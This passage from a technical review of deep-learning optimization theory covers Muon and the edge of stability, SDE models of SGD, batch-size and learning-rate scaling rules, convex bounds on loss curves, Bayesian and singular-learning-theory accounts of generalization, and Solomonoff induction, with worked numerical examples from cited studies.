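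The central flow can't reproduce an offset like this for gradient descent, because it caps the sharpness at 2/η. Lee and Lee attribute the offset to the formula's assumption that every update points in the sharpest direction, which real updates often don't. They therefore measured curvature along the update itself, using the fraction of the first-order predicted decrease in loss that curvature cancels. The median fraction was about 1 or less for every optimizer.

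The agreement is unsurprising, because the fraction exceeds 1 exactly when a step raises the loss, so any run that makes steady progress must usually stay below 1. The fraction came close to 1 in many runs, which is more informative because it means curvature was cancelling nearly all of the expected gain.

With Muon, the optimizer DeepSeek used, effects that coincide in simple cases of gradient descent can occur at different times. For gradient descent on a one-dimensional quadratic, three things happen together when the curvature is 2/η: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses it, and the system is on the border of instability. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Muon without its usual momentum on language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. A version of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled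 off near 2/η, but in a model with 130 million weights, steps stopped changing the loss on average before that sharpness reached its limit.

Successive updates also tended to point in opposing directions, though they were far from exact reversals even as larger batches brought them closer. Chen and colleagues proved that the curvature along Muon's updates can't determine how successive updates align. Even on a quadratic loss, they can point in similar or opposing directions at the same curvature and learning rate. Models that represent training as an oscillation between two points therefore leave out much of what Muon does.

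Chen and colleagues also raised the learning rate partway through training in their models with 22 million and 130 million weights. The loss rose at first, but by the end of the schedule the validation loss could be lower than without the increase. A rule that reduced the learning rate whenever the loss rose would have missed that improvement.

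## Minibatch noise, adaptive optimizers and learning-rate schedules

The central flow, rod flow and Edge Flow describe training with gradients computed on the full dataset, so they leave out the noise that minibatches add. If single-example gradients have covariance Σ, the noise from a minibatch of B examples has covariance Σ/B.

### SGD as a random walk downhill

Consider n steps, few enough that ∇L hardly changes. The downhill movement adds up to nη∇L. The noise partly cancels, so its total size is only about η√(nΣ/B). If each step takes a time η, the noise after time t is √(tηΣ/B). Theorists therefore model SGD by a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

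dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(ηΣ(w)/B) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio η/B, so doubling both should halve the number of steps and otherwise leave training unchanged, which is called the linear scaling rule. For example, 100 steps with η = 0.1 and B = 256 move the weights by 10 times the gradient and add noise whose standard deviation is 0.0625 times that of a single example's gradient. Fifty steps with η = 0.2 and B = 512 give the same two numbers.

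The stochastic differential equation (SDE) model of SGD assumes that steps are small, that successive minibatches are independent, and that only the mean and covariance of the noise matter. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that SGD and the SDE then agree in the weak sense, meaning that their averages over many runs are close, though individual paths need not be. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that the proof requires an unrealistically small learning rate, so they tested the approximation at ordinary learning rates.

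Simulating the SDE would take far too much computation. A more practical approximation takes l times as many steps as SGD, each 1/l the size, and combines two minibatch gradients at each step to amplify the noise, which the smaller steps would otherwise reduce. With l = 5, each update uses twice the first gradient minus the second. This combination still equals the true gradient on average, but its noise has 2² + 1² = 5 times the variance of a single minibatch gradient's. The process is ordinary SGD when l = 1 and provably approaches the SDE as l grows.

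For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves hardly changed as l rose to 32, so the SDE described SGD well. With a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, the curves settled on a different path from SGD's. The SDE leaves out the gradient's own contribution to each step's squared length, η²‖∇L‖². A larger batch reduces the noise but not this contribution, so the omission matters once the batch is large enough.

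Li and colleagues used this to predict when the linear rule would fail for networks with normalization layers and weight decay. If the noise variance is R times the squared gradient late in a small-batch run, the rule should fail once the batch size grows by a factor of more than about 2(1 + R), or 22 when R = 10. The predicted limit was close to the batch sizes at which test error began to rise.

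They also replaced minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Full-batch training reached 75.5% test accuracy, SGD 89.4% and the Gaussian version 89.3%. Some researchers have argued that real gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian. This is unresolved, but any such tails made almost no difference to accuracy here.

### The square-root rule for Adam

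A single learning rate has to suit both steep and shallow directions. Adam reduces this problem by dividing each weight's averaged gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, note that Adam can only rescale individual weights, so it can't fully correct for steep directions that combine many weights. This is one reason researchers are interested in optimizers such as Muon.

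Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that the division also changes the batch-size rule. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the root mean square is about σ, the standard deviation of the noise, which is proportional to 1/√B for batch size B. After k steps at learning rate η, the weights have moved by kη/σ times the gradient, and the noise has added a variance of kη². Quadrupling the batch size halves σ, so doubling η and taking a quarter as many steps leaves both the movement and the variance unchanged.

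The full rule also adjusts Adam's running averages. The average of the gradient commonly gives the newest value a weight of 0.1, and the rule multiplies this weight by the same factor as the batch size. Starting from 0.1, the rule can't be applied to a batch more than ten times larger, because the weight would exceed 1.

When Malladi and colleagues applied the rule to CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192. In larger tests, ImageNet accuracy varied by at most 1.5 points and language models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by at most 0.5. They also showed that no SDE can describe these optimizers when the gradient is much larger than the noise.

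The theory doesn't single out the square-root rule as firmly as this suggests. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of possible rules with the square root at one end, and *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) notes that a rule can preserve the equation but change the initial state of the running averages. Still, measurements on language models are close to the square-root rule. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate grew with batch size B as B^0.558 for a fixed 10.4 billion training tokens. Quadrupling the batch size therefore multiplied the best learning rate by 2.2, compared with 2 under the square-root rule and 4 under the linear rule.

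### Does noise explain generalization?

The gap of 14 percentage points between full-batch training and SGD suggests that noise is what makes networks generalize. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to close a similar gap without minibatch noise. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding one change at a time:

| Training method | Updates | Accuracy |
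|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on smaller blocks of data | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and the limit on gradients closed about nine-tenths of the gap, so most of it was an optimization problem. The penalty closed the rest. It comes from a calculation showing that SGD with small finite steps behaves on average as if the loss had an extra term:

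(η/4) × average over minibatches of ‖∇L_minibatch‖²

This term favours weights where every block of data has a small gradient. Adding it explicitly to SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%, as one would expect if SGD already had the same bias.

These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. When Geiping and colleagues replaced them with ten fixed variants of each image, fully deterministic training reached 95.11% accuracy and SGD reached 95.20%. So good generalization on this task doesn't require randomness. The result doesn't show that noise has no effect, because the penalty reproduces a bias similar to the one minibatches produce.

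In worst-case theory, SGD has a larger advantage than it appears to have on CIFAR-10. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* proves that on some convex problems SGD gets within ε of the best test loss in about 1/ε² steps, while full-batch gradient descent needs about 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps versus 100 million.

Other work finds that noise changes which solution training reaches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that noise attracts networks towards simpler subnetworks. A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero gets no gradient from any minibatch, so its weights stay at zero. Near that point, noise multiplies the weights by random factors. If the factors are 1.5 and 0.5 with equal probability, the average size stays the same, but a step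 of each leaves the weights at 75% of their original size, so in a typical run they shrink towards zero. Noise can also favour flatter regions, for the same reason that the swings at the edge of stability do.

Most of these effects matter when a network sees its data repeatedly and many solutions fit equally well. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) compared this setting with one-pass training, where it found that noise did not improve generalization. When the researchers lowered the noise partway through a noisy run, its loss curve quickly came to match that of a run with low noise throughout. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also learned similar functions. The researchers describe noisy SGD as following a "golden path", the route that noiseless gradient descent would take.

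The 2026 language-model measurements fit this account. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the final loss differed by less than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens. For one-pass training, the evidence therefore favours AISI's suggestion that noise is a by-product of saving computation. It supports the claim that noise never affects behaviour less strongly, because two models with nearly equal loss can still behave differently on rare inputs.

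### How large a batch is worth using

If noise brings no benefit in one-pass training, the choice of batch size is mainly a trade-off between time and computation. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a simple model of it in 2018. On a quadratic loss with gradient g and Hessian H, the best step lowers the loss on average by

(decrease without noise) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(gᵀHg)

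The best learning rate has the same denominator. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when B is much smaller than B_noise, but hardly helps when B is much larger. At B = B_noise, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum amount of data. Batches beyond roughly this critical size waste computation. Gradients usually shrink during training while the noise remains, so there is reason to increase the batch size as training goes on.

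*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an empirical law in which the critical batch size depends mainly on the number of training tokens, D, and equals 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. For the 10.4-billion-token runs above, the law gives a critical batch size of 1.2 million tokens, and the loss did start to worsen slightly at 2 million. For DeepSeek's 45 trillion training tokens, it gives about 60 million, though this extrapolates far beyond the runs used to fit the law. DeepSeek used a batch size of 100.6 million tokens.

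The law is a fit to finished runs. Theory explains why there is a critical batch size but doesn't derive the exponent.

### A convex bound that predicts loss curves

The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually. The warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run, then reduces it to zero in a cooldown, during which the loss drops suddenly. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that a bound for convex functions reproduces the loss curves under both schedules, even though neural network losses aren't convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

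Let γ be the base learning rate and ηₜ the schedule that multiplies it. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to some target weights w*, and G a limit on the size of the gradients. The expected value of L(w_T) − L(w*) after T steps is then at most

D²/(2γ Σₜ ηₜ) + (γG²/2) × [Σₜ ηₜ²/Σₜ ηₜ + Σ_{k<T} (ηₖ/Σ_{t>k} ηₜ)(Σ_{t≥k} ηₜ²/Σ_{t≥k} ηₜ)]

The term with D is large if the steps are too short to reach the target, and the rest of the bound is large if they are too long, especially near the end of training. With D = G = 1, 10,000 steps and the best γ for each schedule, the bound is about 0.033 for a constant rate, 0.022 with a cooldown over the last 20% of training, and 0.020 if the rate falls linearly throughout.

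The function L = |x| shows why a cooldown helps. Its slope is 1 or −1 however close x is to the minimum at 0, so with steps of 0.1, x can end up jumping between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. Only shorter steps lower the loss further. The bound likewise shows the sudden drop only when gradients don't shrink to zero, and in practice minibatch noise keeps them from shrinking that far.

The bound had the same shape as the loss curves of a language model with 210 million weights. It correctly predicts that the best base rate for the cosine schedule is about twice that for warmup-stable-decay, and that the best rate falls as 1/√T. It also makes predictions that researchers can use:

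- **Changing the schedule.** The best rate for linear decay should be e^0.7, or about 2, times the best rate for a 20% cooldown. Measurements on a model with 124 million weights matched this almost perfectly, and the switch lowered the loss from 2.9660 to 2.9535.
- **Extending a run.** To double a run's length, the bound says to multiply the constant rate by 0.525 after the point where the short run's cooldown would have begun. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01, which would otherwise have taken 6% more training. However, the loss fell more slowly after the change than the bound predicted.

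Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why a convex theory works here. One possible reason is that the proof uses convexity only among the points the run visits and the target, so the loss can have any shape elsewhere. It may also help that the predictions concern ratios between learning rates, in which the unknown D and G cancel, so the theory can get these ratios right even if it gets the loss wrong. However, the bound is for SGD and the language models were trained with AdamW, so it can't explain differences between optimizers.

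In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues offered a more geometric account, comparing the loss to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping riverbed. A high learning rate η moves the weights quickly downstream but keeps them bouncing between the sides, which hides the progress. If the gradient noise in a steep direction has variance σ², the bouncing adds about ησ²/4 to the loss, provided ηS is small, where S is the curvature in that direction. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore removes nine-tenths of the added loss.

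The two accounts are compatible, since a valley with a straight river, such as L = ½Sx² − y, is convex. The convex bound is better tested and makes quantitative predictions, while the valley picture explains what progress training was making before the loss dropped. The sudden drop alone can't confirm the valley picture, because Schaipp and colleagues reproduced it on a simple two-dimensional convex function. Neither account in its simple form explains why curvature increases during cooldown. The edge of stability may explain this, because lowering the learning rate η raises the curvature limit 2/η.

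### Momentum, normalization and weight decay

Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum, v ← βv + ∇L, and each step is −ηv. Each gradient eventually moves the weights by η(1 + β + β² + …) = η/(1 − β) times its size. If the weights hardly move while these contributions add up, SGD with β = 0.9 is therefore equivalent to plain SGD with ten times the learning rate.

Momentum has a distinct benefit when steps are large enough for curvature to matter. On a noiseless quadratic with curvatures from 1 to 100, plain gradient descent at its best learning rate leaves about 14% of the error after 100 steps, while the best momentum settings leave less than a millionth. This standard calculation doesn't show how much momentum helps a real network whose curvature keeps changing.

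Normalization layers have a consequence that theory describes well. They rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before them by a constant changes nothing. The gradient is then perpendicular to those weights, and their overall size ‖w‖ stays constant under gradient flow. A finite step along a perpendicular direction always increases it:

‖w‖² → ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L‖²

Weight decay of strength λ shrinks ‖w‖² by about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step. When the two effects balance, each update turns the weights by an angle of about √(2ηλ). Geiping's SGD baseline uses η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which gives an angle of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees.

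In these layers, weight decay therefore sets how fast the direction of the weights changes, without restricting which functions the network can represent. This explains why test error sometimes rises a while after a cut in the learning rate. The lower rate reduces the size at which the weights settle, and as they shrink towards it, the amount each step turns them rises again. The argument applies only to weights followed by a normalization layer.

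It also doesn't explain why normalization helps so much, which is one of AISI's open problems. Warmup, the initial rise in the learning rate, has no role in the convex bound, although nearly every large run uses it. Researchers also don't agree on why Adam outperforms SGD on language models. Frederik Kunstner and colleagues concluded in 2023 that noise is not the main cause, and that the main cause might be Adam's similarity to an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient.

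## Training as sampling from a Bayesian posterior

The differential equations for SGD follow the weights step by step. A coarser idealization ignores the path and asks only how likely training is to end at each function. Draw a network's weights at random, as at initialization. The probability that the network computes the function f is f's prior, P(f). Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior:

P(f | data) = P(f) × P(data | f) / P(data)

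In the simplest version, P(data | f) is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 otherwise. Drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the networks that fit would then sample the posterior. The idealized model assumes that training returns each function with its posterior probability.

For example, let f(x) = ReLU(abx), where a and b are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Of the nine weight settings, five compute the zero function, two compute ReLU(x) and two compute ReLU(−x). A training example with x = −1 and correct output 0 rules out ReLU(−x). The posterior then gives the zero function a probability of 5/7 and ReLU(x) 2/7. Both fit the data equally well, so the preference for zero comes entirely from the number of weight settings that compute it. If the idealization holds for real networks, their inductive bias exists before training starts.

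### Do SGD and random sampling reach the same functions?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) estimated both probabilities for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves about 10³⁰ possible functions that fit the 10,000 training images. They trained the network a million times with SGD from different initial weights, stopping each run once the network fitted every training image. They also drew a million samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process, which describes a random network of infinite width.

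SGD and Bayesian sampling had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under Bayesian sampling. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. The probabilities of functions under training and under Bayesian sampling were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks, for a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and for other optimizers such as Adam.

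This test is easier to pass than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 separate probabilities, one per image. Agreement therefore mostly means that SGD and the Bayesian sampler are likely to get the same few images wrong. The infinite-width NTK, which is supposed to describe gradient descent, still failed the test, because the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The larger gap in the evidence is that the Bayesian samples came from an infinitely wide network instead of the one SGD trained.

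### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, sampled finite networks directly. They drew each of LeNet's more than 10,000 weights uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly. The training sets had to be small, from 2 to 32 images, because random guessing labels 32 images from two classes correctly only about once in 4 billion tries.

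The guessed networks did about as well on new images as SGD-trained networks with the same training loss, where the loss was measured after rescaling each layer to a standard size. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. Comparing at equal loss matters because SGD usually reaches lower losses and does much better overall.

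Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement between SGD and guessing to a poor initialization. The large initial weights produce large outputs, so the gradients almost vanish once the network fits its training images, and SGD effectively stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from this initialization averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. Widening the network helped SGD but made little difference to guessing, while extra depth hurt both. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

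Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) studied larger datasets by restricting every weight to +1 or −1. Their program moved between possible networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and was less likely to move to combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. They used the record of visits to estimate how many networks have each combination. The "random" columns below show the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all their training images. Both tasks have ten classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

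| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with simulations by Yang and colleagues, who used more data and found that typical solutions often generalize as well as SGD's. The gap does shrink in percentage points, but the ratio of the random networks' errors to gradient descent's rose on MNIST, from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600, and fell on Fashion-MNIST, from 1.7 to 1.4.

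Even so, a typical network that fits 600 images is right far more often than the 10% expected by chance, so the architecture supplies much of the bias. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves one reason for this. Suppose a small ReLU network of width w and depth d explains the data. A large network of width W and depth D can contain a copy of it, and most weights outside the copy can vary freely as long as they don't disturb it, so one small solution corresponds to a huge volume of solutions in the large network. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a randomly chosen large network that fits the data then needs about wdWD examples to generalize. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that is 300,000 examples, although the large network has about 10 million weights. The theorem also allows some wrong labels, but at these sizes the bound is informative only if fewer than about one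 label in 3,000 is wrong.

### Comparing a sampled posterior with ordinary training

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of a finite 20-layer ResNet on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, simulates a particle sliding over the loss surface and periodically records its position. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient calculations on the full dataset, and the whole experiment used as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD over the data.

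Averaging the predictions of 720 posterior samples gave better accuracy on ordinary test images than a single SGD run or an average of 50 SGD networks. The idealization treats one training run as one sample, so this comparison doesn't test it directly. The results on corrupted images are more relevant, because individual posterior samples were much less robust to many kinds of noise than SGD-trained networks. Under heavy corruption, a single SGD network beat even the averaged samples. SGD networks and posterior samples can therefore behave differently on unfamiliar inputs even when both do well on familiar ones.

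The sampling may also have been incomplete. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that independent runs differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some corruptions, which suggests that each run explored a different region.

### Singular learning theory

Classical Bayesian statistics describes how a posterior changes as examples accumulate. It assumes that one setting of the weights is best and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from it. Under these assumptions, the posterior shrinks to a narrow Gaussian around that setting. Neural networks break both assumptions. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function, and if a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. The best settings therefore form surfaces, which can cross each other, and the Hessian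 has eigenvalues of zero because the loss is flat along them.

Statisticians call such models singular, and Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to handle them. The theory measures the volume of weights near a solution that have a loss within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

In a classical model with d weights, λ is d/2. For instance, if the loss is a² + b², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. When the network f(x) = abx learns to output zero, its loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero along both axes. The weights between −1 and 1 with a²b² < ε cover an area of 2√ε(2 + ln(1/ε)), so λ is ½. At ε = 0.0001, this area is 0.22, compared with 0.0003 for the disc.

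The coefficient determines how much posterior probability a region of weights receives:

1. The probability is proportional to the integral of e^(−nL(w)) over the region, weighted by the prior. Here n is the number of examples and L(w) is the average loss in nats.
2. Let L be the lowest loss in the region. Weights with a loss more than about 1/n above L contribute little, and the others fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ.
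3. The integral is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm, called the free energy, is F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Suppose one solution has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 10, and another fits perfectly but has λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are 100 + 92 = 192 and 461, so nearly all the probability is on the simpler, less accurate solution. With 100,000 examples, they are 1,115 and 576, and the order reverses. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 40 ln n, at about 43,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) calls this mechanism internal model selection, following Watanabe. The formula omits smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior, which can shift the crossover point.

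### Measuring the coefficient in real networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, a program takes many small steps that follow the gradient downhill, adds random noise to each step, and pulls the weights gently back towards the start. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

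where β sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses. A direction in which the loss rises as a parabola adds ½ to the estimate, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a flat one adds nothing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the result can distinguish the complexity of networks with similar training losses.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated local learning coefficient while training two small transformers, one that learned natural language and one that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate's trend changed, and most of these stages coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and outputs. This result suggests that the coefficient is useful for detecting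 such changes, but it doesn't show that Bayesian model selection caused them.

A low coefficient should also make a network easier to compress, because most of its weights don't have to be stored precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a version of this in which the extra length of a code for the data includes the same λ ln n term as the free energy. For the solution with λ = 50 and 43,000 examples, that term is about 530 nats, or 770 bits. On the Pythia language models, estimates of λ correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed, and the relation was linear for some compression methods. This connects the theory to the compression and PAC-Bayes bounds.

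By 2026, researchers had applied the estimator and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, doubt that the estimates at this scale are local. With standard settings, the sampler moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the pull back toward the trained weights is made strong enough to prevent this, the data has almost no influence on the samples.

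Ji and colleagues therefore confined the samples to a region where predictions stay the same. They studied 144 components of Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task at 154 points in training, and measured each component's importance by removing its output. Changes in the curvature around a component's weights tracked changes in its importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence about individual components. Curvature is also an older and simpler measure than λ.

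### A path or an equilibrium?

The main objection to the whole approach is that gradient descent follows a path, whereas a posterior describes a random process that has run long enough to forget where it started. Such a process does exist. In the notation of the SGD equation, it is

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(2/n) dW

After enough time, the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to e^(−nL(w)), which is the posterior for a uniform prior. SGD follows a similar equation but has different noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that the two match only if gradient noise has the same size everywhere and in every direction. Real gradient noise varies. For example, it vanishes for a neuron whose weights are all zero, while the noise in the equation above would soon push such a neuron away from zero.

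*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate a posterior near one optimum, if its settings are chosen for that purpose. But we can't use this result to predict which optimum training reaches. Ordinary runs also lower the learning rate and stop after one to a few hundred passes through the data, far too soon to explore other optima.

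One reply is that the idealization doesn't need equilibrium, because the random draw could happen at initialization. Mingard and colleagues describe SGD's probability of reaching a function as the size of the function's basin of attraction, the set of initial weights from which training leads to it. If functions that fill more volume also have larger basins, SGD will return them about as often as a Bayesian sampler would. This argument would also apply to deterministic training, which Geiping and colleagues found can generalize as well as SGD. However, no theorem guarantees that basin sizes match volumes in ordinary networks, and the guessing experiments show that they sometimes don't.

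Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two processes on a network small enough for exact calculations. The network squeezes six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct them. It gives each number a direction in the plane, and good solutions form regular polygons:

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, which leaves out one number | 7 | 0.0687 |
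| Hexagon, which represents all six | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The hexagon fixes three more weights than the pentagon, and each of those weights adds ½ to λ. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. Samples from the posterior switched between 600 and 700 examples.

SGD passed through many of the same polygons, with a plateau in the loss at each one. Whenever the loss dropped, the estimated λ rose. But SGD never switched from pentagon to hexagon, even with 1,000 training examples, where the posterior favours the hexagon. Chen and colleagues accept that neither kind of transition implies the other, since two solutions can be too far apart for SGD to cross between them. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every transition in training has a matching transition in the posterior. Their analysis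 supports this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two.

The pattern of falling loss and rising complexity also fits the saddle-to-saddle account, which derives it from gradient descent and predicts when transitions happen during a run. The Bayesian account instead predicts how many examples each transition takes, and it has no general rule for converting examples into training steps.

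### Does a low coefficient explain generalization?

For a true Bayesian learner, the theory predicts that the expected loss on the next example is the increase in free energy from adding that example, which is about L + λ/n. With λ = 50 and n = 43,000 examples, the excess over L is only about 0.0012 nats. A network with a billion weights could therefore generalize well if its λ were small enough.

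Joar Skalse, who worked on the comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that this still doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. A preference for low λ helps only if functions with low λ suit the task, and someone could design a network in which most settings of the weights compute a useless function. Skalse's example is a learner that uses 15 parameters to represent fourth-degree polynomials, which need only five. Singular learning theory applies to this learner, but whether it generalizes depends on whether its parameterization favours the right polynomial.

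A commenter replied that it isn't obvious which polynomials have the lower λ in this example. Another, Foré, objected that the theory addresses a different question from the one most deep learning researchers care about, and that critics shouldn't count this as an error. Neither reply refutes Skalse's main point. Madhow and Wang's theorem does more to answer it, because it shows that in ReLU networks the functions with large volume include those a much smaller network can compute.

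Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a separate problem. The free energy formula becomes exact as n goes to infinity, but in a network with many weights it can be badly wrong at any realistic n. Suppose a million directions each have a curvature of 10⁻⁶ and the prior is a Gaussian with variance 1. With 10,000 examples, these directions add about 5,000 nats to the exact free energy. In the formula, each direction adds ½ to λ, so together they add 4.6 million nats to λ ln n, and the terms the formula omits are just as large. Estimating λ by sampling can avoid part of this error, because directions this flat barely affect the estimate at that scale. But the estimate then measures how many directions matter at one particular resolution, which isn't the λ in Watanabe's theorem.

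*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly applicable to SGD, and calls its validation so far preliminary. Even for Bayesian learning, the result depends on the prior. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs by definition. A network's prior follows from its architecture and initialization, so researchers have to measure or prove which functions it favours.

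## Ideal predictors: Solomonoff induction and Bayesian prediction in context

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, with more weight on shorter programs. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the prior probability of a string x as

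P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next symbol is a is then P(xa)/P(x).

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits and is eliminated.

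### What the ideal guarantees

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a more general version, which mixes programs that compute probabilities and so covers random sources such as coin tosses. The guarantee takes two steps:

1. Suppose a program of K bits computes the true source of the data. That program is in the mixture with weight 2^(−K), and no other term is negative. The mixture therefore gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives it.
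2. Log loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the true source's by at most K bits, however long the sequence is.

If the shortest program for the source has length K = 1,000 bits, then over a million symbols the mixture's average loss is at most 0.001 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the source from the start. K depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most the length of a translator between the two languages.

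The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose the source follows one rule for 900,000 symbols and then switches to another. Storing the switching point takes about 20 bits. The mixture may predict almost perfectly until the switch and then incur those 20 bits of loss all at once.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because calculating P(x) requires knowing which programs will ever print x, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Running more programs for longer gives a better estimate, but we can never tell how far it still is from P(x).

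### Is training a search over programs?

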